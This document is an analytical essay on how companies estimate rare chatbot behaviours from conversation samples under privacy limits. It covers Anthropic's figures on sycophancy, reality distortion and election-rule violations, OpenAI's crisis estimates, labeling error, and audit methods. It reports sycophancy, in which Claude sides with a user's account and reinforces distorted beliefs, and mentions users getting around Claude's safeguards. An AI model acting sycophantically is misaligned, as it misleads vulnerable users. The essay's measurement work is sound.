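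Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where the user didn't. These figures don't quite fit the overall rate. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and an average of 15% on other topics, so the overall rate should be about 10%. The company may have calculated the figures on slightly different sets of conversations. A discrepancy of one percentage point is too small to matter for a common behavior, but it is 500 times the published rate of election violations.

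Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels. Staff revised its instructions and checked a small number of its judgments on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. People who send feedback may differ from other users, as they may have in the study of reality distortion. If Sonnet 4.5 tends to accept one side of a story, it might also fail to notice when another version of Claude does so, which would make the estimate too low.

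Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6. This result comes from a stress test rather than a new sample of traffic. Staff selected shared conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. The test shows that the newer model recovers better from a bad start, but not that the 25% rate has fallen to 12.5%, because most real conversations don't begin with a sycophantic reply. If some of the selected failures were Opus 4.6's own, the selection also put that model at a disadvantage.

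### Election requests

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) adds that the analysis used a random sample of 250,000 US consumer conversations from September 21 to 27, and that the 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. The share the company observed must have been lower. An upper limit of 0.01% is 25 conversations in this sample, which is the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of about 15. Because the 0.01% may be rounded, the count could have been from 6 to 25. A reader who took the 0.01% as the observed share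 would probably overstate it by about two thirds.

The 0.002% must refer to the whole sample, because 0.002% of the roughly 14,400 political conversations would be less than one conversation. If it is the observed share, the labeler flagged about five conversations, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate of up to about 0.005%. If it is an upper limit like the 0.01%, the labeler flagged one conversation or possibly none, since one flagged conversation in 250,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.002%. Wrong flags could account for the whole figure, with five needed under the first reading and one under the second.

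Both readings support the claim that such requests were rare among US consumer users that week. They don't show how often Claude complied, because the rate counts only requests. They also provide little evidence about organized influence campaigns, whose operators could use Claude through its API, which the sample does not cover.

The September rates do not apply to Election Day. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September. If requests for voting advice grew in proportion, they made up between 0.06% and 0.1% of conversations that day. They may have grown faster, because people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic says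 that misuse "remained rare," which would be true even after a tenfold rise from 0.002%.

The definition of a category can matter as much as the date. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used data from the Anthropic Economic Index and put politics at about 0.5% of US conversations. That is close to Anthropic's 0.51% for elections and voting, but about a tenth of its 5.75% figure. Much of the gap probably comes from Anthropic's broader definition of politics, which includes social issues and help with government services.

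### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

Labeling mistakes can inflate a count of users more than a count of messages, because false flags are scattered across many users, while a person in crisis may send many messages that show it. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that everyone sends 25 messages a week, that the labeler wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, and that one flagged message is enough to count a user. The mistakes would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages, but they would fall on about 0.025% of users, more than a third of the 0.07%. If OpenAI calculated its figures this way, the message rate is more reliable than the user rate, although the user rate is easier to understand.

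For its broader study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI tested its classifiers on 149 public conversations. A test of that size can rule out only false positive rates above about 2%, so it would be far too small for a behavior this rare.

### How much labeling error each rate can absorb

The table shows how easily false positives could distort each rate. The second column gives the false positive rate at which they would make up half of the published figure. The third gives the number of conversations without the behavior that reviewers would have to read, with none falsely flagged, to rule out a false positive rate that high with 95% confidence.

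| Published rate | False positive rate that would explain half of it | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in guidance conversations, 9% | 1 in 21 | about 60 |
| Severe reality distortion, 0.076% | 1 in 2,600 | 7,900 |
| Signs of distorted action, 0.018% | 1 in 11,000 | 33,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 messages |
| Requests that broke election rules, 0.002% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

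A small audit could therefore support the sycophancy rate if its conversations resembled the ones Anthropic counted. The human check of 50 conversations for severe reality distortion was far too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1 in 2,600. Claude's false positive rate may be lower than that, particularly after the screening step has removed so much ordinary traffic, but the published validation doesn't show this. To support the election rate, reviewers would have to read more conversations than Anthropic analyzed.

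The smallest rates are still useful because false positives can only add to a count. If the labeler flagged five conversations in 250,000, it found at most five real violations. It may also have missed some. The true number would be at most about ten if the labeler catches half of all violations, and about 25 if it catches a fifth. Even 25 is only 0.01% of the sample, so the behavior would still be rare there.

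### Who is missing from the samples

In 2026, the AI Observatory project objected that company reports filter out much sensitive use and that outsiders cannot corroborate them. Anthropic's published methods partly support the first complaint. The screening step in the study of reality distortion removed users with malicious intent, and staff withheld from outside researchers some clusters that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. But the studies of reality distortion and personal guidance were designed to measure sensitive conversations, and they reported unflattering rates.

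Most of the gaps in these samples are deliberate. All of Anthropic's rates above come from Claude.ai, and the studies of elections and reality distortion cover only consumer accounts. The data for the three outside research groups also left out the Team and Enterprise plans and the API. For these groups, Anthropic included conversations from its coding tool only if they came from consumer users who had opted in. Samples drawn from stored data can't include accounts with zero retention, whose conversations the company does not store. OpenAI's replay method has similar gaps.

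The effect on a rate depends on the size of the excluded traffic and on what happens in it. If a is the share of all traffic that the company samples from, then

overall rate = a × (rate in the sampled traffic) + (1 − a) × (rate in the excluded traffic)

The published rate of severe reality distortion in consumer conversations with Claude is 0.076%, and Sharma and colleagues' method gives a confidence interval of about 0.072% to 0.081%. Suppose these conversations are half of Claude's traffic. The overall rate would be 0.038% if severe reality distortion never occurs in the other half and 0.152% if it is three times as common there, and both rates are outside the interval.

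Rates measured on Claude.ai could be too high or too low for Claude use as a whole. Much business use is probably coding and document processing, where distortion is rare. But a study of Claude.ai also misses lonely or distressed people who use companion apps or counseling services that reach Claude through its programming interface. The instructions in those apps may also make Claude more agreeable than it is on Claude.ai.

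The second complaint, that outsiders can't corroborate the rates, is harder to answer. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address their own questions, and that data on real use is concentrated in a few companies. The three outside studies only partly addressed the complaint, because Anthropic still drew the samples and ran the labeler, and the outside groups studied other subjects instead of repeating its published estimates.

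Anthropic's studies do agree that relationships are a leading topic for these behaviors. Sharma and colleagues found the most distortion in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the later study of personal guidance found more sycophantic conversations about relationships than about any other topic. The studies used different definitions and samples taken four months apart, which makes the finding more credible than either result alone. But both used Claude models as labelers, so a shared tendency to misjudge conversations about partners and families could have produced the same pattern twice.

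## How can rare behaviors be counted under privacy limits?

### Naming the behavior in advance

A company loses the fewest rare cases if it decides what to count before looking at the data. It can then tally the answers to a fixed yes-or-no question, which Anthropic recommends over cluster sizes for measuring prevalence. The privacy risk is low because the count contains none of the users' words.

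OpenAI already publishes similar data in Signals, a monthly series on how people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a model sorts messages into labels that the company chose beforehand, no researcher reads the messages, and the published figures include differential-privacy noise. The *Data Dictionary* lists a monthly sample of 100,000 messages. The most detailed labels describe work activities rather than faults, but the same method would work for a safety question. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI has estimated, a month's sample would contain about ten such messages, with a sampling error of about three. Noise at an epsilon of 1 would increase that error by only a tenth.

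The gaps in the Signals sample would matter more for a safety count. OpenAI leaves out deleted conversations, users who opted out of model training, and banned accounts. An abuse count that excludes banned accounts would miss many of the clearest cases. The model also receives at most ten earlier messages from the conversation, so it might not detect that a belief had grown from a passing suspicion.

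A company can build its list of faults from safety tests, user complaints and public conversations. It can also find faults by clustering an earlier month's conversations without preset categories, but those clusters need their own privacy protection.

### Screening before grouping

A count of confirmed delusions doesn't show the company what the cases have in common. To find this out, Sharma and colleagues had Clio group only the conversations that their labeler had already rated moderate or severe. Claude summarized the relevant behavior in each conversation, so the summaries described the fault rather than the user's request.

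One of the resulting clusters contained about 50 conversations in which users had adopted conspiracy theories and often acted on them, for example by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. These were about 1 in 30,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. Without screening, and with clusters as large as the Stanford study's, they would have made up less than 4% of an average cluster.

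The clusters also exposed a fault in the labeler. It was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but among 539 conversations it picked out, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users demanding that Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. The team could see the mistake without reading any conversations, but not from the tally alone, which counted both patterns as the same behavior.

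Screening weakens privacy because it shrinks the pool of conversations that Clio clusters. Annamalai and colleagues tested attacks that use planted conversations and found that they succeeded more often in small samples. For reality distortion, planted conversations that passed the screen would be clustered with about 7,200 others instead of 1.5 million. However, the random draw still happens before screening, so most targets would never enter the sample.

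### Larger samples and longer periods

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, five million would cost about $2,400, so a company can afford to look for quite rare behaviors. Having a stronger model rate every conversation would cost much more, which is another reason to screen with a cheap one.

The company can also pool several weeks of sampled conversations before it applies the minimum. The table shows how many weeks of sampling would give a behavior a 95% chance of meeting a minimum of 15 or 100 conversations, if the labeler makes no mistakes.

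| True rate | 250,000 a week, minimum 15 | 250,000 a week, minimum 100 | 1 million a week, minimum 15 | 1 million a week, minimum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 18 | 94 | 5 | 24 |

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially. If it chose 100 and kept sampling 250,000 conversations a week, it would need about 20 weeks of samples to report a behavior that occurs once in 50,000 conversations.

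A company may release several models in half a year, and a pooled count would mix them, so ending each period when a new model comes out is better than ending it with the calendar quarter. Anthropic did something similar for METR, choosing a sampling window that spanned a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. The periods also shouldn't overlap. If the company publishes exact counts for weeks 1 to 5 and for weeks 2 to 6, a reader can subtract one from the other to learn how much the counts for weeks 1 and 6 differ.

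With differential privacy, the company should pool the weekly counts and then add noise once. If it adds noise separately to five weekly counts at an epsilon of 1, their sum has noise of 3.2, compared with 1.4 for a single pooled count.

A larger sample exposes more people. If the company samples 1% of its traffic and publishes one count at an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for the traffic as a whole is about 0.017. Sampling 5% raises it to about 0.08, which is still strong protection.

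### A privacy budget for safety counts

A company can count several rare faults at once by giving the questions about them a larger share of the privacy budget. Suppose it asks 100 yes-or-no questions about five million conversations, with a total epsilon of 1, and five of the questions concern dangerous faults. If those five share 0.8 of the budget and the other 95 share 0.2, the noise in each safety count falls from 141 under an even split to about 9, slightly below the sampling error for a fault that occurs once in 50,000 conversations. The noise in each of the other counts rises to about 670, which is a 1.3% error for a topic with 1% of the conversations but a much larger one for smaller topics.

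The company also saves privacy budget by promising to publish the five safety counts whatever they turn out to be. One version of Razeghi's system uses part of the budget to choose which concepts to publish. If it uses half of an epsilon of 1 to choose ten concepts one at a time, each choice has an epsilon of 0.05. A concept with five records is then only about 13% more likely to be picked in a given round than a concept with none. A rare fault would have little chance of being chosen, and less budget would remain for counting.

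### Publishing "fewer than 15"

A company that uses a minimum of 15 without adding noise can print "fewer than 15" and the sample size where it would otherwise leave a blank. Readers would know that the company asked about the behavior and could calculate an upper limit on its rate. Anthropic did something similar when it published the upper end of a confidence interval for requests for voting advice.

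The limit is about 1 in 11,400 for one sample of 250,000 conversations, and repeated samples can lower it. If the company prints the same entry for twelve months in a row and the true rate doesn't change, readers can rule out rates above about 1 in 21,000, because a more common behavior would probably have reached 15 at least once.

For a behavior on a list fixed in advance, printing "fewer than 15" reveals no more about individual users than a blank in the same row of the table. It is not safe for categories that the system found by itself, since an entry such as "coded hallway lights, fewer than 15" would reveal that someone had talked about them. "Fewer than 15" should also cover zero, because if the company printed zeros separately, it would confirm that at least one person was in the category.

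### What safety staff can see

Anthropic's safety staff work without most of these limits. Their version of Clio keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check on cluster descriptions and lets a few authorized employees trace the results to accounts. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team may read its conversations in a secure environment.

Besides the accounts that generated search-engine keywords, the staff found a group that used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of them. Before the 2024 US elections, most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that broke its rules, such as writing campaign material. The staff also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems after Claude became able to operate a computer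 in October 2024.

The three abuse cases all involved large groups or a large amount of traffic. K-means would probably absorb conversations showing a rare fault into larger clusters, even without a minimum cluster size. To find a rare fault, the staff would do better to have the model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and then read the few it flags.

Outsiders can't check these findings. Tamkin and colleagues describe two of the clusters as large but don't say how many accounts or conversations they contained, so readers can't calculate a rate. Anthropic could hardly publish the evidence, since it consists of conversations and accounts. Anthropic also decided itself which accounts had broken the rules.

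Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, while OpenAI has previewed a system that looks for risks across several interactions without needing access to sensitive customer data. An OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Such a system might count behaviors that Sharma and colleagues could not, because their data covered only single conversations. But if OpenAI's staff can't see the conversations behind a flag, they will have the same trouble as researchers in checking whether the flag is correct.

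### Auditing the labels without releasing the text

A company could have a few people read flagged conversations in a secure setting and share only the number of correct and incorrect labels outside it. The reviewers could be employees who already have permission to read conversations, or outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a labeler with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% checks five million conversations. It flags 450 real cases and about 5,000 ordinary conversations. The company doesn't know how many of the flags are real, so reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 5,450 and find 165 real cases.

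The count of 165 has a sampling error of about 12. If the company publishes it with noise at an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The combined error is 12.4, so the noise widens the uncertainty by less than 1%. Readers can estimate that 8.3% of the flags are real, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 9.5%. That is about 450 real cases, or between 385 and 515. Without the audit, a reader who assumed every flag was real would have reported 5,450.

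Even a much stricter epsilon of 0.1 would widen the uncertainty by only about half. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, found something similar in simulated audits of two models, one that predicts whether people released from prison will reoffend and one that predicts who has public health insurance. The auditor saw only noisy counts of right and wrong predictions for each racial group. With 1,000 records, the results were reliable at an epsilon of 0.5 or more, and with over 5,000 records, an epsilon of 0.05 was enough. The small sample was a bigger problem than the noise. Even with exact data on 1,000 people, more than 10% of the samples pointed to bias against the wrong group where the true difference was seven percentage points. The outcomes in these audits were far more common than a chatbot fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, so the simulations don't test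 the rare case directly.

Counts like these can be enough to act on. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables to analyze an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits. The analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Adding noise matters more when the audit releases many numbers. A labeler usually scores each conversation and flags those above a cutoff, so its error rates depend on the cutoff. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) warns that publishing the exact error rates at every cutoff can let someone with prior knowledge reconstruct the private test data, and proposes publishing a noisy version instead. The company can avoid most of this risk by publishing results for one cutoff.

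The audit of flagged conversations leaves out the 50 real cases that the labeler missed, which are too thinly spread to find by random reading. The company could run a second, looser labeler and read a sample of the conversations that only the second one flagged. If there were 20,000 of these, including 40 of the missed cases, a random 1,000 would contain about two. Finding two would suggest about 40 missed cases in that group, with an upper limit of roughly 145. Cases that both labelers missed would remain uncounted.

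Human review is less private than any purely automated method. At one minute each, the reviewers would spend about 33 hours reading 2,000 private conversations, about 1,835 of which the labeler had flagged by mistake. Anthropic says that nobody, including its employees, sees the underlying conversations when it uses Anthropic Insights for research. To allow human review, it would have to change that promise or ask users for permission, and those who refused might well have the most sensitive conversations.

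### Sealed hardware instead of readers

A model could do some of the checking inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed hardware that one of Google's designs uses. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which two parties agree on a plan, such as a question a company may ask about a user's messages. An openly available model carries out the plan on the sealed machine, which releases only the agreed result. In one example, a company learns what share of a user's conversations are about work, and the program withholds groups smaller than three. Anyone can verify which program ran, but the prototype is not yet secure because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

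For rare behaviors, the method could prove to outsiders that a company asked the question it says it asked. It couldn't prove that the model answered correctly, and the design assumes that the model usually does. The hardware also couldn't verify that the company had supplied a fair sample of its traffic. *Auditor in a box* suggests that outside auditors with access to the company's systems should return regularly to check for such gaps. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a similar proposal, notes that an observer may learn something about the text from how long the model takes to produce each word.

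Companies have tried the hardware for testing AI models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how Singapore's AI safety institute and the auditing organization AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The evaluators couldn't see the model's internal parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. An earlier pilot, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute but used an open-source model as a stand-in. Neither trial involved users' conversations. If the same arrangement worked for conversations, outside researchers could run their own labeler on a company's traffic without reading it, and the company couldn't tailor its answers to their questions.

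### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. In Europe, people have a legal right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from 300 paid participants. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Donors share their whole history, so researchers can follow a person's belief from one conversation to the next and check every label against the text.

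These collections are small for studying rare behaviors. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion, 202,590 conversations would contain about 154 cases. At 1 in 50,000, they would contain four. The number of people matters even more. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, about one of the 1,252 donors would. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo presents the AI Observatory as an independent check on company reports. It pooled 24,521 conversations from seven datasets, so at 0.076% it would have about 19 cases of severe reality distortion, spread across 52 models.

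Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from the companion app Character.AI with participants who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, while people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The rate of reinforced delusions among such donors could therefore overestimate the rate among all users. The study corrected for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such corrections depend on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm.

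*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that established ChatGPT users who agreed to a follow-up donation had almost the same median use as those who didn't, 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But the researchers had already selected this group, and similar amounts of use don't show that the conversations were similar. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which recruited paid users in the same four countries, describes its participants as a convenience sample that does not represent the population.

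The bias is probably worse when people choose single conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts that users of companion chatbots had donated this way. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Donated histories are more useful for testing a labeler than for estimating how common a behavior is. Researchers can run the labeler on all 202,590 conversations and read only the ones it flags. Because the behavior is rare, nearly all the conversations don't contain it, so the number of false flags divided by the total gives the false positive rate. If that rate were 0.1%, they would read about 200 false flags in a few hours and measure the rate to within about 14% of its value.

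That is precise enough to reject a bad labeler, but not to correct a company's count of a rare fault. Auditing the company's flags is worth the greater loss of privacy because it needs no such correction and tests the labeler on the company's own traffic.

Donation also raises privacy concerns, because donors write about people who have not consented to share their information, such as the tenant's neighbors. The teams that collected histories in the four countries removed names and other personal details automatically. This removal may not be enough, since masking names did little to stop language models from identifying the people in Anthropic's interviews.
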